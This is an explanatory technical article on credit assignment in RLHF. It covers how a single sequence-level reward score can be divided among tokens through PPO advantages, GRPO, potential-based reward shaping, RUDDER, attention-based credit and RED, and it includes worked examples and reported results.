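# Credit assignment and dense rewards for sequence-level human feedback

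## How does one score for a whole response train each token?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People choose between several responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any response a numerical score. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but the reward model usually gives a single score to the finished response. Credit assignment means working out how much each token contributed to that score.

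Suppose a user asks about the history of the Eiffel Tower. The model answers in five sentences, four of them accurate and one with the wrong opening year, and the reward model scores the answer 0.3. A dull but accurate answer might also score 0.3, and so might a very good one that breaks off early. The score doesn't distinguish the wrong year from the good sentences around it. Training still has to act on individual tokens, because the model's output is a sequence of tokens.

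The difficulty is much older than language models. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), who trained simulated robots to walk in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, described it as the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. In text, the delay grows with the length of the response. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a typical response in early RLHF at about 500 tokens and a solution to a hard competition math problem at 10,000 to more than 30,000.

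### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of decisions. In each state the learner picks an action, which leads to a new state, and rewards arrive along the way or at the end. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the state $s_t$ is the prompt and the tokens written so far, $(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The action is the next token, $y_t$. The policy $\pi$, the rule for choosing actions, is the language model itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. The model trained in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it had that many possible actions at each step.

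Each new state is the previous text with the chosen token added to the end. Sun (2023) emphasises in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* that the trainers know this transition rule in advance. A robot's designers, by contrast, can seldom predict exactly where a step will land the robot. All the randomness in the process comes from the policy's own sampling.

The same training run can also be described as a bandit, a problem with one decision and one payoff. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described their set-up this way in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models: a prompt arrives, the model responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. The whole response is then a single action, so there is no credit to divide. But the training algorithm worked token by token. Zhong, Shan and colleagues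 (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, regard this mismatch as one likely reason open-source versions of the method perform below their potential.

### From comparisons to a score

Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people to score responses on an absolute scale, but found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently. In experiments on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking.

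The usual bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

$$P(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^1)}}{e^{r(x,y^1)} + e^{r(x,y^2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^1) - r(x,y^2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

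Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

To fit the reward model, the trainers minimise $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big)$ over the collected pairs, where $y^w$ is the response that the person preferred and $y^l$ is the other. This raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's, most strongly when the model has the two in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the difference between scores, adding 10 to every score would leave the fit unchanged, so Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs to make the human-written demonstrations average zero. The reward model is normally a language model with a new final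 layer that outputs one number, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the common practice of reading that number at the last token.

A comparison between two whole responses gives no direct information about their parts. This was less of a problem in earlier work on games and simulated robots, where Christiano and colleagues showed people video clips of one or two seconds. They applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the sum of the rewards within each clip, so their model learned a reward for every time step although people judged only clips. Ziegler and colleagues replaced that sum with one score for the whole text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and Ouyang and colleagues kept the single score.

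The score is also noisy, so even an exact division of it among tokens would spread its errors among them. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the choices of the rest with 69.6% accuracy.

### The reward at each token

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in most of this early work, changes the policy in small steps and expects a reward at every action. Zhong and colleagues write out how open-source implementations meet that requirement:

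$$r_t = \begin{cases} -\beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} & \text{if } t < T, \\[2ex] r(x,y) - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} & \text{if } t = T. \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning began. The reward model's score appears only on the last token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this arrangement as the usual one. Such a reward is called terminal or sparse, while a dense reward is given at many points within the response.

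The logarithmic term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It lowers the reward for a token when the policy gives that token more probability than the reference model does, and raises it slightly when the policy gives it less. With $\beta = 0.02$, as Ouyang and colleagues used, a token with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model gets a penalty of $0.02 \times \log 2$, or about 0.014. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a larger coefficient, 0.05, in most runs. Over a whole response, the penalties add up to $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

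So every token does receive a reward of its own, but this doesn't solve even part of the problem. The penalty depends only on the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and neither comes from the human comparisons. If training has doubled the probability of the correct opening year in one response and of an incorrect one in another, both tokens receive the same penalty. The penalty can even work against quality. If the reference model favoured the wrong year, a policy that has learned the right one is penalized every time it uses that year. At the first update, when the policy has the most to learn, it is identical to the reference model, so every penalty is zero.

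The penalty has a different purpose. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* says that it keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output and keeps responses close to those on which the reward model trained. The second function matters a good deal. When the experimenters weakened the penalty, summaries at first improved, but under heavy optimisation people liked them less and less while the reward model's predictions stayed high. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, people judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. To that extent it favours ordinary, fluent prose, but it cannot identify the sentence that made someone prefer one response to another.

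### From rewards to updates

Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, estimate which change in the model's parameters $\theta$ would raise the expected total reward $J$. The estimate has the form

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes token $y_t$ more likely in its context, and $\Psi_t$ multiplies it. A positive $\Psi_t$ makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. An algorithm assigns credit through its choice of $\Psi_t$.

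Schulman and colleagues list several choices that give the right gradient direction on average but differ in how noisy they are. An obvious one is the return, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$, which is the sum of the rewards from a given token to the end of the response. Many applications of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, but Ziegler and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did not. Without a discount, the return at every token is the reward model's score, apart from the KL penalties.

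A better multiplier is the token's advantage, which measures how much better the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. The advantage is $A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$, where $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is the expected return after choosing token $y_t$, and the value $V(s_t)$ is the expected return if the policy continues the partly written response $s_t$. According to Schulman and colleagues, using the advantage as the multiplier gives almost the lowest noise possible.

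Advantages are easy to interpret in text generation because each token only extends the text. Ignoring KL penalties, the advantage of any token before the last is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in expected score from writing it. The last token's advantage is the actual score minus $V(s_T)$.

A two-token example shows how this helps. Each token is A or B, and the policy picks each with probability 1/2. The response AA scores 1, and the other three possible responses score 0. The policy still equals the reference model, so the KL penalty is zero. The expected score is 1/4 before the first token. It rises to 1/2 if the first token is A, because the second token is also A half the time, and falls to 0 if the first token is B.

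AB and BA therefore receive the same score, although BA failed at its first token and AB only at its second. The table compares the exact advantages with a cruder multiplier, the response's score minus the average score of 1/4.

| Response | Score | Score minus average (both tokens) | Exact advantage, opening token | Exact advantage, closing token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | +3/4 | +1/4 | +1/2 |
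| AB | 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/2 |
| BA | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

The crude measure penalizes the opening A of AB for the B that follows it, but such errors cancel given enough samples. An opening A occurs in both AA and AB, and the average of +3/4 and −1/4 is +1/4, exactly its true advantage. A few samples are enough with two tokens, but with 500, the multiplier on any one token also reflects 499 other choices. Schulman and colleagues give this mixing of effects as the reason noise grows with episode length.

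### Training with a critic and without one

Nobody knows the exact values for a real language model. PPO estimates them with a critic, a learned model that predicts the return of a partly written response. Ouyang and colleagues started their critic from the reward model's own parameters. The critic's predictions then enter a formula from Schulman and colleagues, generalized advantage estimation, which without a discount reads

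$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

with the value after the last token set to zero. Each $\delta_t$ is the surprise at one token: the reward there plus the change in the prediction. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the later surprise counts towards an earlier token.

PPO thus gives each token its own advantage, but how precisely it assigns credit depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, an exact critic reproduces the last two columns of the table. At $\lambda = 1$, the formula becomes the return minus $V(s_t)$, and the opening A of AB again receives −1/4, even with an exact critic. In between, it receives $1/4 - \lambda/2$, or −0.225 at $\lambda = 0.95$. Low values of $\lambda$ isolate a token's own contribution, but they rely on the critic's predictions, and errors in those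 predictions bias the update. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance, since more data does not remove it.

Training a critic to predict well is hard because it has to learn the value of every unfinished response from a score that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives this as a reason to doubt that the critic will be accurate at each token. A critic also takes a lot of compute. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it is typically as large as the policy.

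*DeepSeekMath* accordingly introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses (64 in that paper) and the reward model scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response gets that advantage. In a group made up of AA, AB, BA and BB, both tokens of AA would get about +1.73 and the tokens of the other three responses about −0.58. These are the values in the table's crude column, rescaled. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the training objective instead of the reward, so all tokens in a response keep the same advantage. The method was first used for mathematics, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also used it to align its model with human preferences.

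Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's advantage is the same at every token when the only reward comes at the end, so it compares whole responses but not the tokens within them. They attribute this to the terminal reward, but it also depends on GRPO subtracting one average for the whole response. PPO gets different advantages from the same terminal reward because it subtracts a prediction that changes from token to token. GRPO also weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the response was generated, and clips that ratio. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that this can make tokens contribute unequally to the gradient, but the differences are unrelated to each token's effect on the outcome.

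The practical harm from uniform credit is less clear. *DRACO* (2026), which trains models on long, multi-step tasks, treats it as GRPO's defining limitation. Zhang calls it a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter responses. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and found that its updates moved along only about two independent directions, whether the group had two, four or eight responses. They suspect uniform credit is one cause, but they did not compare it with token-level advantages, and the model still learned faster with larger groups. One score per response can train a model well. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

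### Where a finer signal could come from

A critic can only spread out information that the final score already contains, so researchers have looked for more detailed signals elsewhere. The reward model processes every token before it outputs its single number, so its internals may show which tokens moved the score. A language model can also be trained directly on comparisons by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and the change in each token's probability can then serve as that token's reward. Annotators can mark the sentences or phrases they object to, though this costs more per response. In reasoning tasks, a process reward model can check each step as well as the answer. Any of these can put a reward on the opening A of AB, but new rewards may change which policy is best unless they follow a rule such as potential-based shaping.

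## When can reward be moved between tokens without changing the best policy?

A reward for partial progress can make a learner worse at its task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their account and reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each move has a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Each round trip therefore adds 1, and an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

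A language model never returns to an earlier state, because every token lengthens the text, but it can still collect a bonus again and again by repeating whatever earned it. If each sentence with a citation earns a little extra reward, the policy may keep adding such sentences long after they have stopped helping the reader.

### The same best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add to the reward for each action

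$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The theorem is that every policy that is best under the new rewards is also best under the old ones, and vice versa. In Klassen's example, let the potential rise by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now costs 4. The round trip costs 2, exactly as it did without any bonus.

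For text the proof takes one line. With no discount, the total reward for a response of $T$ tokens becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Here $s_1$ is the prompt alone and $s_{T+1}$ is the finished response. If the potential of every finished response is zero, shaping changes the total for every response to a prompt by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_1)$. Every policy's expected total then shifts equally, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which is useful because real training runs stop short of the optimum. Shaping doesn't alter the KL penalty, so these results still hold when the penalty is included.

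Reward shaping can change the best policy if the potential isn't zero when a response ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two possible end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If the starting state has zero potential and there is no discount, the learner receives 1,000 for the first ending and 110 for the second, so it favors the ending with the lower original reward. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because it reached the step limit.

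In text, every finished response is its own end state, so the warning applies fully. Suppose the potential is a classifier's estimate of how polite the response is so far, and a response ends with an estimate of 0.8. If the last token's reward does not subtract that 0.8, training maximises the reward model's score plus the politeness estimate. The last token's reward must also subtract the potential when a response is cut off at the length limit.

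Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any extra reward that lacks the potential-based form changes the best policy in some task. Such a reward can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising all the reward transformations that preserve the best policies of a given task. For example, doubling every reward does not have the potential-based form, but it leaves the best policy unchanged if there is no KL penalty. With a KL penalty, doubling only the reward model's score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the penalty's coefficient, so the best policy moves further from the reference model.

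### Paying for changes in the predicted score

The theorem allows any potential, but some are more useful than others. Schulman and colleagues point out that if the potential is the policy's own value function, the value under the shaped rewards (the expected sum of later rewards) is zero at every state. Each token's reward is then the change in expected score it causes.

In the two-token example from the previous section, where only AA scores 1, the value is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after an opening A and 0 after an opening B. With these values as the potential, the first token of AA receives $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ and the second receives $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. They sum to 0.75, the original score of 1 minus the starting value of 0.25. The totals for the other three responses also drop by 0.25, so AA still scores 1 more than each of them.

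| Response | Terminal reward | Value as potential | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0, 1 | +0.25, +0.5 | +0.5, +0.5 |
| AB | 0, 0 | +0.25, −0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| BA | 0, 0 | −0.25, 0 | 0, 0 |
| BB | 0, 0 | −0.25, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last column uses a method that Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) call return decomposition in *RUDDER*. They train a recurrent neural network on finished episodes to predict the final return at every step. Each step's reward is the change from the previous prediction. The first step's reward is its full prediction, with no starting value subtracted, so the rewards for AA add up to the full score of 1. Because the network makes mistakes, an extra reward at the end corrects any difference between the sum of the rewards and the true return.

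If a redistribution keeps the total reward of every episode the same, each policy has the same expected total as before, so the best policies are the same. This guarantee is simpler and broader than the shaping theorem. It holds however the redistribution divides the total, so a poor network can't change the objective as long as the final correction is applied.

A good network also removes the delay. After an opening A, the next redistributed reward is +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so its expected value is zero and a learner can judge the opening A by its immediate reward alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the delay disappears exactly when the expected redistributed rewards are the differences between consecutive $Q$-values, where $Q$ is the expected return after taking an action. In text, where each token leads to one known state, these are the value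 differences in the table.

Value differences can also appear without deliberate reward shaping. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) interpret the token log-ratios of a model trained by DPO as rewards with these differences added.

### The same expected gradient

Two reward schemes can have the same best policy and still move the policy in different directions during training, depending on how the algorithm uses the rewards.

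Policy-gradient methods can multiply every token's gradient by the total reward of the response. Moving reward between tokens while keeping the total the same then changes neither the expected gradient nor any single update. More often, these methods credit each token only with the rewards from that token on, since a token cannot affect what came before it. In that case, moving reward between tokens can change the update even if the total stays the same.

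Let $R$ be the score of a response and $r'_1, \dots, r'_T$ the redistributed rewards, which add up to $R$. Leaving the KL penalty aside, a terminal reward gives every token a return of $R$. The redistributed rewards give token $t$ a return of

$$G'_t = R - P_t, \qquad P_t = r'_1 + \dots + r'_{t-1}.$$

The expected gradient therefore changes by $-\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t P_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\big]$. Now suppose that $P_t$, the sum already paid out, depends only on the text before token $t$. Then it is a constant as far as the choice of $y_t$ is concerned, and

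$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) \,\big|\, s_t\big] = P_t \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = P_t \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s_t) = 0.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. For the same reason, a policy-gradient method may subtract a baseline, which Schulman and colleagues allow to be any function of the states and actions that precede the current action.

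Redistributing reward across tokens leaves the expected gradient unchanged if each token's reward depends only on that token and the ones before it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call such a redistribution causal. The last token's reward can depend on the whole response, because the response is complete by then, so a correction at the last token is safe.

For text, every causal redistribution that keeps the total reward is a case of potential-based shaping. The state contains every earlier token, so if each token's reward depends only on the tokens so far, the running total $P_t$ is a function of the state. It can serve as the potential, with zero for finished responses. The shaped reward is then $P_{t+1} - P_t = r'_t$ for each token before the last and $R - P_T = r'_T$ for the last. The same argument would not work for a robot whose state is its position, because the position doesn't show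 how much reward the robot has already received.

Weights computed from the finished response break the condition. Suppose the scores in the example are instead 1 for AA, 0.8 for AB and 0 for any response that opens with B. Suppose also that a method uses each finished response to divide its score between the tokens. For AA, it assigns 90% to the first token and 10% to the second, but for AB, it assigns 20% to the first and 80% to the second.

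| Response | Score | First token's reward | Second token's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| AB | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The totals are unchanged, so AA is still the best response. But the second token receives 0.1 if it is A and 0.64 if it is B, so an algorithm that credits it only with rewards from that point on will learn to write B, and training will settle on AB. The algorithm ignores the second token's effect on the first token's reward, which is 0.9 if the second token is A and 0.16 if it is B. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because it lowers both options by the same amount. Crediting each token with the total reward does help, but it discards the method's division of reward between the tokens.

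Even an equal split has this defect, because the score it divides is known only at the end. If 500 tokens each receive 1/500 of the score and the algorithm credits each token with its own reward and all later ones, the first token gets credit for the whole score and the last for 1/500 of it. If all responses have the same length, the expected update at each position still points in the right direction, but it shrinks steadily towards the end.

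Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) claim in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the shaping guarantee holds for a division of this kind, with a potential that contains the finished response's score. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered two ways of dividing a return that use information from later in the sequence, but they preferred to use differences between predictions because rewards that depend on later steps are prone to high variance.

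### The speed of learning

The noise in the gradient estimate can change even when the expected gradient does not. Under the original scores, only AA gets 1. If the first token is A and the second is a logistic choice between A and B at even odds, controlled by a single parameter, the gradient of the log-probability is +1/2 for A and −1/2 for B. With a terminal reward and no baseline, sampling A then gives a gradient estimate of 0.5 and sampling B gives 0, so the average is 0.25.

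With the value as the potential, the rewards are +0.5 and −0.5, and both samples give an estimate of exactly 0.25, so one sample is enough. If the potential after the opening A is −10 instead, the rewards become 11 and 10, and the estimates become 5.5 and −5. These still average 0.25, but their standard deviation is 5.25, compared with 0.25 for the plain terminal reward, so a learner would need about 440 times as many samples for the same precision. All three schemes have the same best policy and the same expected gradient.

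The choice of potential also affects exploration. A lecturer at Brown University (2024) explains that a potential close to the best achievable value steers the learner towards good states early on, while a terrible one can waste exploration and slow convergence. The lecturer adds that the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. This is less reassuring for a language model, because its training usually ends after a fixed budget, whether or not it has found the best policy.

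PPO complicates matters, because its critic already does much of what a potential would do. Generalized advantage estimation works from the surprise $\delta_t$ at each token. With $\hat V$ for the critic's estimate and a potential in the reward, that surprise becomes

$$\delta_t = r_t + \big[\hat V(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[\hat V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big].$$

The advantages depend on the critic and the potential only through their sum, so shaping the reward with a potential has the same effect on them as adding that potential to the critic's output. Schulman and colleagues make the same connection when they describe their estimator as a discounted sum of rewards shaped by the critic.

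If the critic is exact, shaping with a potential $\Phi$ leaves every advantage unchanged at any $\lambda$. The true value under the shaped rewards is $V - \Phi$, so the potentials in the rewards cancel those in the values. A potential can improve the advantages only if it contains information that the critic has not yet learned.

The other extreme is a critic that outputs zero for every text. With a terminal reward, the only nonzero prediction error is at the last token, and it reaches each earlier token multiplied by $\lambda$ once for every step back. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the signal halves about every 14 tokens. A token 100 places before the end receives 0.6% of the score, and the first of 500 tokens receives the score multiplied by $0.95^{499}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-12}$.

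When $\lambda$ is below 1, an inaccurate critic biases the advantage estimates, and more data would not fix this. Schulman and colleagues show that the bias disappears at $\lambda = 1$, however bad the critic is. Dense rewards reduce the number of tokens between a choice and the reward that follows it. If the opening sentence has 25 tokens and a reward arrives at its end, then at $\lambda = 0.95$ the first token receives that reward multiplied by $0.95^{24}$, or about 0.29.

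The zero critic is a worst case, because PPO's critic learns during training, although Zhang describes its quality in language models as a matter of debate. As the critic improves, it carries information from the end of a response back to the beginning, so a dense reward helps less. GRPO has no critic and no $\lambda$, so it has no such decay for a dense reward to correct. It uses only the response's total reward, so moving reward between tokens changes nothing unless the algorithm also starts to treat tokens differently.

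The early evidence on how much time a good redistribution saves comes from games. Arjona-Medina and colleagues built a grid task of 20 moves in which only the first two matter. The right pair of moves gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while every other choice gives 50 immediately. As the delay grew, their method learned the task exponentially faster than the three forms of potential-based shaping they tested, even though they had derived the potentials from their own redistribution. They attribute the difference to the original delayed reward, which shaping leaves in place. In text, this objection doesn't apply when the potential is the exact value, because shaping then gives each token the same reward as their method, apart from a constant at the first token.

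The gains were smaller on 52 Atari games, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues added the method to PPO. The combination learned faster than plain PPO on 32 games and slower on 20, and its final scores were higher on 29 and lower on 23. Games with long delays benefited most. Arjona-Medina and colleagues caution that the method might not help when rewards are not delayed, that its recurrent network has trouble with very long sequences, and that redistribution can add spurious rewards. If the prediction rises and then falls for no good reason, redistribution rewards one step and penalizes the next, although neither affected the outcome.

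## How can a reward model's score be divided among the tokens?

Arjona-Medina and colleagues had to train an extra network to predict an episode's return before they could divide it. In RLHF, the reward model already assigns a score to text, and several research groups have reused it to divide that score among tokens without collecting new annotations. Their methods use different evidence to estimate each token's contribution.

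### Equal shares

Uniform smoothing uses no such evidence. It gives each of the $T$ tokens the same reward, $R/T$, where $R$ is the score of the response. If the algorithm credits a token with its own reward and all later ones, token $t$ receives

$$G'_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \frac{R}{T} = R\,\frac{T-t+1}{T}.$$

Early tokens therefore receive more credit than late ones, whatever they are.

Equal shares can still help PPO while its critic is poor. Suppose again that the critic outputs zero for every text and that $\lambda = 0.95$. A terminal reward has almost vanished by the time it reaches the start of a 500-token response. With equal shares, each token collects its own share and a shrinking fraction of the later ones:

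$$\frac{R}{500}\,\big(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots\big) \approx 0.04R.$$

All but about the last 60 tokens receive within 5% of this amount, so training raises or lowers the probability of nearly the whole response together, much as under GRPO. A dense reward can therefore speed up training without identifying the important words. To show that a method finds them, researchers need to compare it with both uniform smoothing and the terminal reward.

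### Attention as credit

Chan and colleagues looked for evidence in the reward model's attention. Each layer of a transformer updates a token's representation using a weighted average of information from other positions. These attention weights are never negative and add up to 1. The reward model computes its score from the last position, so the weights at that position show how much it uses information from each earlier one.

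Attention Based Credit (ABC) takes these weights from the last layer and averages them over the attention heads, which are parallel sets of weights. It then rescales them so that the weights on the response's own tokens add up to 1. If $a_t$ is the weight on token $t$, the token's reward is

$$r'_t = \mu\, a_t R + (1-\mu)\,R\,\mathbf{1}[t = T],$$

where $\mu$ is the fraction of the score that ABC divides, and the rest stays on the last token. The reward model computes the weights anyway, so the method costs almost nothing. It does require the reward model and the policy to split text into the same tokens.

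Chan and colleagues argue that this is potential-based shaping, with the potential

$$\Phi(s_t) = R \sum_{k<t} a_k.$$

But a potential must depend only on the state, and here both $R$ and the weights come from the finished response. The same opening sentence therefore has one potential if the response ends well and another if it ends badly. The paper's notation gives each partial text a single ending, which is correct only if the policy always picks its most probable token. Even then the proof fails, because the shaping theorem requires the equation to hold for every possible token. A less probable token leads to a different ending, with a different score and different weights, so the change in potential is no longer $a_t R$. The paper suggests averaging over endings when the policy samples its tokens. That would give a true potential for a fixed policy, but its changes would not equal the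 rewards that ABC assigns.

ABC still leaves the best policy unchanged, because the rewards add up to $R$ for every response. This holds even at $\mu = 1$, where Chan and colleagues say their own proposition would fail. However, ABC doesn't meet the condition for an unchanged expected gradient, because its weights depend on later tokens.

Another weakness of ABC is that it gives every token in a response credit of the same sign. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if the attention weights highlight both a good and a bad passage, ABC treats them alike. The sign is also partly arbitrary, because the reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point. Adding 10 to every score would change a response's score from −1 to 9 and turn all its token rewards from negative to positive. The policy would also gain from writing later tokens that draw attention away from earlier ones, because more of the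 extra 10 points would then still be to come.

Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks. A small model, GPT-2, continued film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. A 6-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts. A 7-billion-parameter model answered single requests and was scored by a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

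| Task | Terminal reward | Uniform smoothing | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

The film review results are the best evidence that attention identifies useful tokens. Uniform smoothing did worse than the terminal reward there, while ABC reached the terminal reward's best level in fewer than half as many steps. The average reward also rose steadily with $\mu$. When Chan and colleagues took the attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model, most of the advantage disappeared. In dialogue, by contrast, uniform smoothing achieved 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came without any information about individual tokens. The differences in summarization are within the margin of error.

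Chan and colleagues also varied the length of the film reviews, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. With the terminal reward, training became less stable as the reviews grew longer, and some runs found a good policy and then lost it. Training stayed stable with all the dense rewards, including uniform smoothing. The terminal-reward runs that succeeded did about as well on long reviews as on short ones, so the main problem with longer reviews was that more runs failed. Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for better settings, which they note might have prevented some failures.

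A policy can also score higher just by moving further from the reference model. On the film reviews, ABC scored higher than the terminal reward at almost every level of KL divergence, which makes that explanation less likely. For dialogue, the ABC model's responses beat those of the terminal-reward model 69.3% of the time in AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic evaluation. This evaluation did not include the uniform-smoothing model, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from attention and how much from having a dense reward.

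### Scores for unfinished text

A reward model can also produce a score at every position. It normally applies its final layer only to the last token, but the same layer can turn the representation of any earlier token into a number. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the changes in this running score as token rewards:

$$r'_t = r(x, y_{1:t}) - r(x, y_{1:t-1}).$$

The token rewards add up to $r(x,y) - r(x,\varnothing)$, the response's score minus the score of the prompt alone. A single pass through the reward model produces all of them. Because the method uses differences between scores, adding 10 to every score would not change the rewards, and one response can have both positive and negative token rewards.

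RED also has a better theoretical basis than ABC. The running score depends only on the text so far, so it is a valid potential, and the prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt. RED therefore leaves the best policy, the expected gradient and the exact advantages unchanged, so it can help only where PPO's critic is inaccurate.

How much the running score helps as a potential depends on what it measures. An ideal potential would be the policy's value function, but the reward model was trained on finished responses with a loss that used only the final score. Li and colleagues state that the model provides a cumulative evaluation at each step, but do not test how well the scores of partial responses predict the final ones.

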